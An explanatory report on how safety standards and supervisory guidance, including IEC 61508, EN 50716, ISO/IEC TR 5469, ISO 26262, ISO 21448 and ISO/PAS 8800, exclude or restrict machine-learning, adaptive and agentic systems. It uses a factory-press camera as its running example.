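# How scope exclusion clauses in safety standards treat learned and adaptive systems

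## Scope clauses and the assumptions they make about software

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing or managing something. Safety standards cover things that can hurt people, such as lifts, cars, infusion pumps and railway signals. Committees of engineers, manufacturers and public bodies write most of them, under organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In banking and some other fields, regulators publish supervisory guidance that serves a similar purpose. Nearly all of these documents have a scope clause near the front, where the drafters state what the document applies to. An exclusion is wording that puts a class of systems, hazards or techniques outside that scope.

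Many of these documents exclude, or rate as unsuitable for safety work, software that learns from data, keeps changing after release or acts with little human direction. The rules for industrial control systems, road vehicles, medical devices and bank models all contain such exclusions, in quite different wording. Some name artificial intelligence, while others exclude it without mentioning it because their drafters assumed that every system has some property that learned software lacks.

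### How a voluntary document gains legal force

Standards are far more binding in practice than their formal status suggests. ISO (2019), in guidance to its committees, calls its standards voluntary and says that legislation always takes precedence over them. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring a standard. The effect of an exclusion depends on how the standard containing it became binding.

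A standard gains legal force most directly when a legislature or regulator cites it in a legal text, which makes compliance a legal duty. US workplace safety rules incorporate many private standards in this way. World trade law also encourages states to rely on standards. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (2026) notes that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives International Standards a special status. Governments that have signed the agreement are supposed to base their technical regulations on International Standards unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A law that cites a standard also adopts its scope clause, so a system outside the scope is also outside that particular legal duty.

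The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets health and safety requirements in general terms. Most of the technical detail comes from harmonised standards written by European standards bodies, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard that the EU has officially listed, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. If the standard's scope clause excludes learned components, a manufacturer who uses one must still meet the legal requirements, but gets no presumption for that component and has to prove compliance some other way.

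Supervisory guidance carries weight because examiners are likely to question banks that depart from it. US agencies have recently eased this pressure. In April 2026, three of them issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which replaced a 2011 text. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), told banks that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism".

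Standards also serve as evidence of good practice. In Britain, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the enforcing authorities want a maker to demonstrate that a system is safe. For established technology, the maker normally does this by conforming to standards and recognised codes. Where none exist, the maker can argue from first principles, but the IET recommends caution if the consequences could be severe and there is real uncertainty. A court hearing a negligence claim can also treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, although it need not accept compliance as a complete answer. If a standard excludes a maker's system, the main effect is extra work, because the maker has to write the safety argument itself.

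### What drafters may put in a scope clause

ISO and IEC committees write under common rules, the ISO/IEC Directives. Part 1 covers procedure, and ISO (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the date when one aligned edition would take effect for both bodies. Part 2 contains the drafting rules, and its 2021 edition requires every committee to include a scope clause. The clause must define the document's subject and the aspects it covers, and so mark the limits of where the document applies. Drafters must word it as statements of fact and may not include requirements, recommendations or permissions.

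A committee can therefore write in the scope clause that a document does not apply to systems using machine learning. It cannot use the clause to prohibit machine learning in safety systems, because a prohibition is a requirement and belongs in the body of the text, where readers can find it and assessors can check it. An exclusion under these rules means only that the document does not cover those systems, so engineers misread it if they take "out of scope" to mean either "forbidden" or "unregulated".

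Another ISO rule makes the second misreading more likely. ISO bars its committees from requiring or recommending compliance with the law anywhere in a standard, because compliance is compulsory anyway and readers might infer two classes of standard if only some mentioned it. ISO rejects even the sentence "This document is not a substitute for legal requirements." It also objected to a draft on crash-test dummies that described the design as intended for worldwide regulatory use, because the phrase could seem to limit where the standard applies. A committee that excludes learned systems from a standard therefore cannot add that their makers must still meet product safety law. It can state as a fact that, for example, a particular EU directive governs such products, and ISO's guidance gives sample wording for this.

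None of these rules binds bank supervisors or medical device regulators, who can put an exclusion anywhere in a document. The 2026 US bank guidance has one in a footnote, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

### What classical assurance takes for granted

Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Much of the classical method comes from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Typically, a sensor detects a dangerous state and a controller triggers a valve or switch that returns the plant to a safe state. Engineers specify how reliable such a function must be by assigning it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest. Lundteigen (2026), in the university course notes *Functional Safety*, compares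 the SIL to the snow load a Norwegian roof must carry, which the builder looks up by location and uses to size the walls.

Engineers can estimate the chance of hardware failure from records of how parts wear out. Software does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, built in by mistakes in the specification or the code, and Lundteigen notes that reliability calculations cannot always account for them. The software part of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, instead regulates how people develop software, including their choice of programming methods and tools. The evidence that a program is safe is then largely a record of orderly development. A learned system may lack such a record even if it performs very well in tests.

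This approach depends on four assumptions. The first is that someone has specified in advance what the system must do. The second is that every part of the design can be traced to a requirement, and that requirement to a broader one. The third is that the version in service is the one the assessor approved, and that any modification goes back for analysis. The fourth is that engineers can list the ways the system might fail, using techniques such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which they consider how each part could fail and what would follow.

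Ordinary software once looked like a poor fit too. Before the 1980s, engineers built protection logic from electromechanical relays, and when programmable controllers arrived, many people doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Lundteigen lists the objections: software was less transparent than wiring, its faults could stay hidden for long periods, people could alter it too easily, and the methods for developing it were immature. The IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998, and programmable safety systems are now routine. Critics of learned systems raise nearly the same points today, which is some reason to expect that today's exclusions will not be permanent. The parallel is limited, though, because programmers could make code traceable by working in a more disciplined way, and that does not work for the inside of a neural network.

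### One camera, built four ways

Take a factory press with a camera above it. The safety function is to stop the press when a person comes within two metres.

In the simplest version, a programmer writes the rule by hand. The controller compares each picture with one of the empty floor and cuts the power if enough of the marked zone has changed. All four assumptions hold. The rule is written down, each line of code implements it, the program does not change, and an engineer can list the faults: a dirty lens, a cut cable, a failed lamp. The controller also stops the press for every shadow and passing trolley, so the factory wants something better.

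The factory then buys a learned system, whose behaviour the developers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. It is a neural network, a program containing a great many adjustable numbers called weights, which the developers set by training the network on thousands of labelled pictures. The requirement "detect a person" still stands, but nobody can write the level below it, which would define a person in terms of pixels. The training pictures replace that definition, and traceability is lost. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes the same point about aircraft, noting that a large network may consist of thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic and that a designer cannot trace them to higher-level requirements.

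The list of faults is affected most, because the network may miss a crouching worker even when the lens is clean and every component works. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit in what a system was specified or able to do that causes a hazard without any part being broken. The IET gives a similar case, in which a model trained only on pictures of people from one ethnic group fails to recognise people from others. Testers can look for such gaps, but the FAA warns that the anomalous behaviour of a learned system may not even be identifiable in advance, which undermines a method that begins by listing failures.

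The assumption that software stays the same after approval still holds for a frozen model, which is a learned model whose weights do not change in use. But the model may perform worse than it did when it was approved if its surroundings change, for example if the factory issues new overalls or moves the lights.

If the camera keeps training on images from its own site, it becomes an adaptive system. If a coat on a stand keeps stopping the press and operators keep overriding the alarm, the camera could learn to ignore still, upright shapes in that corner, and weeks later miss a person standing there. The assessor tested a version that no longer exists, so the last of the four assumptions no longer holds. The European Parliament's summary of the machinery regulation lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the products that require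 third-party conformity assessment. That phrase plainly covers the adaptive camera, but it is less clear whether it covers the frozen one.

The last version is an agentic system, which chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. The factory tells it to keep people safe and the line running, and gives it control of the press, the camera mount and the trolleys. It may slow the press, turn the camera for a better view, send a trolley elsewhere, or restart the press after a stop. Its weights may well be frozen, so the design is nominally fixed. But the assessor, who used to examine one function with one safe outcome, now has to examine sequences of actions that nobody wrote down. The IET notes that in complex systems generally, interactions between the parts can lead to accidents that the formal analysis missed. In this version, the system chooses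 the interactions while it runs. A system can be adaptive, agentic or both.

### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA calls the frozen camera "learned AI" and the adaptive one "learning AI." Developers train learned AI offline, assure its safety and then release it, and it stays static in operation, while learning AI continues to change in the operating environment. The FAA avoided the common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think they referred to an internet connection. According to the FAA, safety depends on whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls a frozen model "locked." The FAA's use of "learned" is narrower than ordinary engineering usage, which covers both types.

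A designer can assure learned AI during design and validation and then monitor it in service like other aircraft equipment. The designer may also collect flight data and retrain the model, but each new version goes through assurance again, which limits how often updates can come. Nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests it may require new regulations, for instance on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

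Freezing a model is not enough to make it fit the existing methods. The FAA expects its current regulations, which set performance goals, to be adequate for learned AI, but it finds the current guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate, mainly because of traceability problems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

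### Five ways of leaving a system out

Drafters have dealt with these broken assumptions in several ways, only one of which lists "artificial intelligence" as an exclusion. The narrow definition in the last row oddly excludes hand-written rules but keeps most learned models in.

| How the document leaves a system out | Example | Effect on a camera of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the technology | The 2026 US bank guidance puts generative and agentic AI outside its scope (OCC) | The agentic version is out, however modest its task |
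| Rating a technique | IEC 61508-3, on software, marks AI-based fault correction "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards | A developer who uses a technique with this rating has to justify the choice to the assessor |
| Limiting the cause of hazard covered | ISO 26262, on road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | A dead sensor is covered; a crouching worker missed by a healthy network is not |
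| Assuming a fixed design | FDA authorisation of a "locked" medical device | The frozen version fits until someone retrains it; the adaptive version never fits |
| Defining the regulated object narrowly | The same bank guidance defines a "model" as a complex method applying statistical, economic or financial theories (Orrick) | The hand-written rule is out; the neural network may be in |

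## Functional safety standards and the "not recommended" rating

IEC 61508, which committees in several industries have used as the basis for their own standards, does not exclude AI from its scope. Part 3, on software, applies to "any software forming part of a safety-related system", according to the current edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). This includes a neural network that stops a factory press. The scope clause excludes only medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series. The belief among many engineers that the standard bans AI from all but the least demanding safety work rests on a single line in an annex table.

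### How the tables grade techniques

For a function that seldom has to act, such as a gas alarm, Lundteigen gives the SIL 2 target as fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 demands. Engineers generally cannot calculate such a figure for software, so under IEC rules a developer who has met every requirement in the standard may claim to have met the failure target as well.

Annex A of Part 3 lists techniques for each stage of development and rates them at each SIL. A late draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), defines four ratings:

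- **HR**, highly recommended. A developer who leaves the technique out should record the reason and agree it with the assessor.
- **R**, recommended, a weaker form of the same advice.
- **A dash**, no recommendation for or against.
- **NR**, "positively not recommended". If a developer uses the technique anyway, the reason should be "detailed during the safety planning and agreed with the assessor".

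The line on AI is in Table A.2, which covers software architecture. These are four of its rows in the 1997 draft:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bag techniques | --- | R | R | R |
| Graceful degradation | R | R | HR | HR |
| Artificial intelligence - fault correction | --- | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | --- | NR | NR | NR |

The 2010 edition kept both the wording and the ratings of the AI entry.

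### Does the entry cover AI in general?

Readers usually ignore the last two words of the label. For example, *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the rule as "not recommended at any SIL level greater than SIL 1" and applies it to AI in general.

The text of the standard supports a narrower reading. The label names one use of AI, correcting faults, and most of the entries just above it are also ways of coping with faults, such as error-correcting codes, retries and falling back to a reduced service. Part 7, which explains the techniques, describes AI that helps to forecast and correct faults "in a very efficient way", because developers could derive its rules directly from the specification and check them against it. That description fits the rule-based expert systems of the period. A neural network has no such rules, and the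 drafters were probably not thinking of one. The praise in Part 7 also seems inconsistent with the rating in Part 3, and Analog Devices took the praise as a hopeful sign that the guidance might change.

Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue for the narrow reading in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. Braband works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They read the entry as referring to a control system that uses AI to repair or rearrange itself after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable. AI that performs the control function itself is, in their view, a feature of the design and not a reaction to a fault.

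*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) takes the opposite view. It links the AI entry to the one below it, on dynamic reconfiguration, and treats repeated learning as a form of reconfiguration. It concludes that current standards forbid or strongly discourage such learning, along with probabilistic behaviour. This is a good argument against an adaptive system, whose weights change in service, but a poor one against a frozen model, which finished learning before it was installed. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in functional safety, makes roughly the same distinction. It gives a robot that learns on the job as an example of dynamic reconfiguration, but counts regular updates as managed changes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged.

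The narrow reading fits the wording better, at least for frozen models. In any case, NR is not a prohibition. The 2010 edition calls the annex tables a guide, and an assessor can accept methods that are not in them. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), allows alternatives that meet the spirit of the standard if the assessor finds them appropriate for the SIL.

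The assessor's agreement may be hard to get, because a maker who departs from the tables can't cite them as support and has to persuade someone whose name will be on the assessment. In 2020 Braband and Schäbe knew of no published complete safety argument for any AI application, so a developer had no accepted example to copy.

### The rest of Part 3

Even if the assessor agrees that the fault correction entry does not apply to the press camera, its developer still has to satisfy the rest of Part 3, which is the larger obstacle. An annex to TR 5469 describes how far each technique in the Part 3 tables works for AI components. Many apply unchanged, including performance testing, interface testing and the analysis of proposed changes. The libraries and compiled code that run a network can follow coding standards like any other program.

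Coding standards and structured programming are very difficult to apply to a trained model, and formal proof works only for portions of the code. The requirements are also hard to specify fully. A developer can write "detect all pedestrians" but cannot easily list every case it covers, such as a person in a wheelchair.

Several of these techniques are rated HR. In the IEC draft, structured programming has this rating at every SIL, and design and coding standards have it from SIL 2 upwards. A developer should also justify leaving out an HR technique, so using a neural network requires several justifications, and deleting the AI entry from Table A.2 would remove only one of them.

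The required rigour of testing is a fairly low barrier, at least at the lower safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard. At SIL 1 and 2, the suggested minimum is evidence with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as testing based on judgement. SIL 3 calls for objective criteria where they are available, and SIL 4 for the highest rigour available, which can mean formal proof. A well-run test programme for a neural network could exceed the SIL 2 minimum on this scale, but the network would still lack a traceable design.

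Person detection may also be easier to specify than most tasks. TR 5469 cites existing standards that break it down into measurable functions, in which a certain number of pixels must return a value within a set tolerance, regardless of the technology used. This works well if the camera only has to detect an object of a given size. It helps less with telling a worker from a trolley, which is the task the factory wanted a network for.

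Braband and Schäbe propose treating the network as a statistical model and giving it a share of the failure budget that engineers normally reserve for hardware. The SIL would not change, because it depends on what happens if the function fails, not on the technology used. If the network received half the budget of a SIL 2 function that seldom has to act, it could miss at most one person in 200. By a standard statistical rule, about 600 independent trials without a miss would support that claim with 95% confidence.

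Six hundred trials is a small number, but the trials would have to represent everything the camera will encounter in use, including crouching workers and new styles of overalls. Braband and Schäbe accept that the approach depends on representative data and on a model suited to the problem. They doubt that operating experience could replace this analysis, because they estimate that it would require 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A thousand machines running day and night would take about 34 years to reach the higher figure. Lundteigen also warns that a software upgrade can invalidate the hours already collected.

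Others doubt that this kind of repair is enough. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), the safety consultant Peter Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety software is itself controversial. For machine learning, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) rejects the basic method of determining a SIL and then applying the measures listed for it. It proposes a separate argument for each system that the chosen measures are sufficient.

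### Rail software standards

The European rail standards have moved away from the IEC wording. EN 50128, for years the standard for railway control and protection software, had an entry for AI used in fault correction. EN 50716, which replaced it in 2023, has an entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" that does not mention faults. The maker of a learned obstacle detector for trains therefore cannot use Braband and Schäbe's argument about IEC 61508.

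CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716 in April 2026, with comments due by 26 June. The draft, *Railway Applications* (2026), does not change the ratings. The AI entry has a dash for Basic Integrity, which the committee associates with work that is not safety-critical. The committee did not feel able to write less restrictive provisions for the other integrity levels, because mature and widely accepted standards for verifying AI do not yet exist.

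The draft does narrow the table's scope to the architecture of software that runs in service, so the table no longer applies directly to support tools or to the production of source code. A signalling engineer could use a language model to draft code or test cases without triggering the AI rating. The standard's rules on tools would still apply. For cloud-based tools whose models keep changing, the draft adds advice that developers record the model version and consider keeping local copies, so that they can reproduce a result later.

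The draft also lists four problems that the committee is not confident anyone can yet solve:

- Training data must be complete enough that an unrepresented situation is sufficiently unlikely to occur.
- Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, so nobody knows how much of it the tests have covered.
- The attraction of machine learning is that it generalises to cases nobody specified, which makes it hard to check that it has learned the correct function.
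- The software may be open to adversarial attack, and it has no grasp of cause and effect.

None of these depends on the software changing in service. The rail committee objects to learned systems in general, so freezing the model would not resolve its objection.

### The machinery report that excludes AI safety systems

In 2021, ISO published ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report on how to include machine learning in the risk assessment of factory machines. The report covers machine learning designed to act within specified limits. Its scope clause excludes machine learning designed to act beyond those limits, where the effects can be unpredictable. The clause also excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors.

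The second exclusion removes the press camera from scope, whether frozen or adaptive. The remaining scope is mostly software that runs or optimises a machine while another system protects people. That is probably the most common use of AI in factories, but the exclusion leaves the report with no guidance on the hardest case.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it contains information but no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim conformity with it. Ladkin points out that courts and other outside organisations may pay little attention to the difference between a technical report and a standard, since they treat both as a guide to professional opinion.

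The report sorts uses of AI along two axes. The first, usage level, depends on how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. The definitions below are from TR 5469, and the examples apply them to the factory press.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A network detects people and stops the press |
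| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network checks the lens for dirt and alerts maintenance staff |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool helps to write the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A planner routes trolleys near the press and so triggers more stops |
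| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect | A scheduler chooses the next job and has no link to the stop |

The second axis is the component's technology class. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that fill the gap. For Class III, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk sufficiently.

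A single product usually contains more than one class. The compiled code and libraries under a neural network are typically Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III. A learned component can be Class I throughout if training produces a simple linear function whose few parameters an engineer can analyse and verify, because existing standards are then sufficient.

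The treatment depends on both level and class. At level D, existing standards apply to every class. At levels A1 to C, existing standards apply to Class I, while Class II needs an additional set of requirements developed for the application. The report provides no guidance for Class III at these levels.

### Two machines classified

The person-detecting camera is at level A1 because it decides on its own when to stop the press. Its trained model cannot be Class I because nobody can review the weights in the way existing standards expect. The model is Class II or III, depending on how far the developer gets with a procedure that divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs.

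For each stage, the developer lists the properties the system should have, finds methods to address them, and sets acceptance criteria. At the data stage, one property might be coverage of the postures and clothing found in that factory. The method could be a structured catalogue of cases, and the criterion could be a minimum number of pictures of each. At the output stage, the developer might require the camera to stop the press whenever its confidence score falls below a threshold. The developer then has to show that meeting all the criteria reduces the risk to a tolerable level. The camera is Class II if the developer can show this, and Class III if there is no known method for addressing some property.

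The adaptive camera is excluded earlier, because a footnote to the classification table limits levels A1 to C to models that learn only during development. Another passage is less strict and advises only very careful consideration before using self-changing systems at those levels. Neither passage gives a method for approving such a system.

In a different machine, a learned controller runs the press and a conventional light curtain cuts the power when anyone crosses it. The controller is outside the safety function. If it cannot interfere with the curtain or the power cut, it is at level D, and the maker can use any class of model, including one that goes on learning. But if the controller's behaviour causes people to cross the curtain more often, the safety function must act more often, and the level is C.

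IEC 61508 has long supported this kind of design. Table A.2, which advises against one use of AI, also recommends a way of containing it, called a "safety bag". This is an independent monitor that prevents the main computer from doing anything unsafe, even if it behaves incorrectly in other ways. The IEC draft recommends the safety bag from SIL 2 upwards, and the 2010 edition keeps the idea under the name "diverse monitor".

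The arrangement works only if the conventional system can detect the danger without help from the AI and has a safe state to impose. A light curtain and a press meet both conditions. An aircraft in flight cannot stop to reach a safe state, and a light curtain cannot tell a self-driving car whether the shape ahead is a child or a paper bag. TR 5469 accepts that a technical supervisor is sometimes not feasible, for instance where decisions are highly complex or the system has learned new behaviour. A human supervisor can make things worse. In TR 5469's example, a driver who has not noticed black ice cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

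Giving the AI more to do can also move it to another usage level. The agentic version of the press system can restart the machine after a stop. Lundteigen lists the rules for resetting a safety function among the required contents of its safety specification, so an agent that decides when to restart is making a safety decision. The same frozen model would be at level D if it only scheduled jobs and at A1 once it controlled the restart. The usage levels do not distinguish an A1 system with one possible action from one with hundreds.

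### Is Class III an exclusion?

A maker who wants to use a Class III component in a safety function is in much the same position as if the component were excluded. The maker has no methods to follow, and an assessor who consults the report will read that none are known.

Unlike an ordinary exclusion, Class III is defined by missing evidence rather than by a type of technology, and its wording applies only "at the time of publication". If researchers learn to verify some property of a network, components that depend on that property can move to Class II without any change to the text. The NR entry in IEC 61508 has no such mechanism, and its wording has stayed the same since the 1990s. Class III components can also still be used at level D.

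The scheme's weakness is that the boundary between Class II and Class III is a matter of judgement. The report presents its classification as an example and sets no threshold for how good the extra methods must be. Two competent assessors could put the same camera in different classes, and the maker has an interest in the lower one. The footnote on learning in service is closer to a traditional exclusion, because it rules out adaptive systems at levels A1 to C however much evidence the maker has.

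### Ladkin's critique

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 is based on a picture of AI that does not fit adaptive control, one of the oldest safety uses of AI. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls, and the crew steered it to Sioux City using engine thrust alone. NASA later built a system for a similar aircraft, the MD-11, that let pilots use their normal controls while a neural network translated their inputs into thrust commands. Ladkin says that engineers trained the network beforehand and that it kept adapting in flight.

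The passages Ladkin quotes describe an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm is ordinary software, which existing standards can handle. An adaptive controller does not divide this way. It contains the neural network and issues commands instead of predictions, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that the report does not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

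The published report addresses part of this criticism. Its wording differs from Ladkin's quotations, which probably come from a draft. It distinguishes a model from its parameters, which hold most of the knowledge, and defines "AI model", a term Ladkin had criticised as missing. A flight controller made of a network and its weights fits that description reasonably well.

The published text still supports Ladkin's conclusion. According to a note, the three-stage diagram omits the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly bound into decisions. The classification table also allows learning in service only at level D, which is for systems with no effect on safety. The MD-11 network learned in service while controlling the aircraft, so it can hardly qualify for that level.

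### Revisions under way

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts that cover requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, so a manufacturer could claim conformity with it and an assessor could check the claim. In April 2026, Part 3, which contains the examples, was a committee draft on which national bodies were still commenting.

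The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and a third is in preparation. According to TR 5469, the entries on AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration are under review for future editions of Part 3, in line with the work of the joint ISO and IEC group on AI and functional safety.

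## Road vehicle standards divided by the cause of the hazard

Car makers use the ISO 26262 series, their industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. Its scope clause does not mention AI, but it divides hazards by cause and excludes the cause of many accidents a learned system could have. ISO has since written two more documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, to cover much of what the series leaves out, and both have their own exclusions.

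### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

The scope clause in the first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles* series, published in 2011, says that the series "addresses possible hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of E/E safety-related systems", where E/E stands for electrical and electronic. The series does not address "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when every part works as designed. The first edition gave brake systems and adaptive cruise control as examples. The second edition, ISO (2018), dropped the examples but kept the exclusion.

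ISO 26262 applies if a corroded connector cuts off the camera in an emergency braking system, or if a programming error makes the car brake on an empty road. On the usual reading, it does not apply if everything works as designed and the car hits someone because its classifier is poor at recognising people in the dark. A maker can therefore follow ISO 26262 carefully without finding out how good the classifier is.

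This division of work was reasonable in 2011. The clause notes that separate performance standards may exist for brakes or cruise control. But the safety of a learned detector depends mostly on how well it performs.

### Which software methods carried over to machine learning

ISO 26262 grades risk by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Part 6, on software, rates development techniques at each ASIL, much as the IEC 61508 tables do. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked how many of those techniques would work on a machine learning component. They counted 75 techniques in the first edition, 34 for single software units and 41 for the architecture that connects them. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units and connect the units with ordinary code. They sorted the 34 unit techniques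 into three groups.

| Result | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies unchanged | Testing with boundary values | The tester does not need to know how the unit works inside |
| Applies if adapted | Walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together | Reviewers cannot read a network's weights as they read code |
| Does not apply | A ban on using one variable name for several purposes | A trained model has no variable names |

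About 40% of the unit techniques, or roughly 14, did not apply at all. The share was similar when Salay and colleagues counted only the recommended techniques. Many of the highly recommended techniques applied unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so the standard was least useful at the highest risk levels.

Salay and colleagues also found that ISO 26262, like IEC 61508, depends on a full specification of each component. A training set cannot supply one, and no list of techniques could solve that problem. They thought that recognising a pedestrian might be impossible to specify even in principle. They suggested relaxing the requirement for such functions and using partial specifications, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. They advised against end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns raw sensor data into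 steering commands, because it leaves no stable components to assess. A later report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through Part 6 requirement by requirement and proposed changes for components trained on labelled examples.

These counts describe an edition that ISO has replaced, so they are mainly of historical interest. Salay and colleagues also judged that a learned component fails as most faulty software does, by giving a wrong output for some input, and they concluded that the existing failure analysis applied. On that view, ISO could have amended ISO 26262. ISO instead wrote a separate standard for systems that cause harm even though nothing in them is broken.

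### ISO 21448 and functional insufficiencies

ISO (2019) published the first version of ISO 21448 in January 2019 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which a committee can issue faster than a full standard. The full standard followed in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk caused by "functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality or by reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons".

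The scope clause in ISO (2022) covers functions where "proper situational awareness is essential to safety" and comes from complex sensors and processing algorithms. It includes emergency intervention systems and vehicles at automation levels 1 (simple driver assistance) to 5 (full self-driving). It also covers remote operators and back offices that can affect a vehicle's decisions.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and faults that ISO 26262 covers. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, lists further exclusions, such as eye damage from the beam of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

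Which of the two standards applies depends on whether something malfunctioned, not on how developers built the function. ISO 21448 covers a hand-written rule that fails to recognise a crouching person just as it covers a neural network that fails in the same way. But it covers only functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, so it leaves out learned software that does other work, such as running an engine.

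### What PAS 8800 covers and leaves out

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, was published in December 2024 and is the first of the three standards to be written for AI. It covers vehicle-level risk that arises from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in the vehicle's own AI elements. A network that misses a pedestrian even though every part is working has an output insufficiency. A bug in the code that runs the network is a systematic error, and a failing memory chip that corrupts a weight is a random hardware error.

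For AI elements, PAS 8800 therefore covers both malfunctions, for which it adapts ISO 26262, and insufficiencies, for which it extends ISO 21448. It also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

PAS 8800 helps the maker build an assurance argument for each project, rather than providing a complete list of approved techniques. According to ISO, AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for a standard to give detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The annexes of PAS 8800 discuss some of the questions that Salay and colleagues raised. One is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another covers how to identify software units within a system based on neural networks.

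The exclusions are spread over the scope clause and the introduction:

- **AI elements outside the vehicle.** A roadside camera might tell cars about objects ahead. PAS 8800 covers the interaction between that camera's AI and the AI in the car, but not how anyone develops the camera. Its developer can use other guidance, or borrow from PAS 8800 if there is none.
- **Software tools that use AI.** PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for these. It does have a clause on the frameworks and tools used to build AI models, so it covers a training framework. A team that uses a language model to write ordinary brake software gets no specific help.
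- **Hazard analysis and risk analysis.** These stay with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specialised documents, such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving.
- **Some vehicles.** Mopeds are out, and so are systems unique to special vehicles, such as those designed for drivers with disabilities.
- **The details of particular AI methods.** The example given is deep neural networks, which is surprising, because most vehicle perception relies on them.

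PAS 8800 also excludes tools through the ISO/IEC TR 5469 usage levels it covers. Its guidance is meant for levels A1, A2 and C, but not for B1 and B2, where developers use AI only as a development tool.

### Retraining and learning in the field

For the period after release, Clause 14 of PAS 8800 covers collecting data from cars on the road, evaluating risks found there, taking countermeasures and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. The trade publication All About Industries describes the result as continuous monitoring with controlled over-the-air updates.

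The part of the PAS 8800 clause that covers changes to the model is titled "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". That sequence suits a frozen model, which the maker retrains offline. PAS 8800 so treats retraining as a normal part of a product's life, with an approval before each release.

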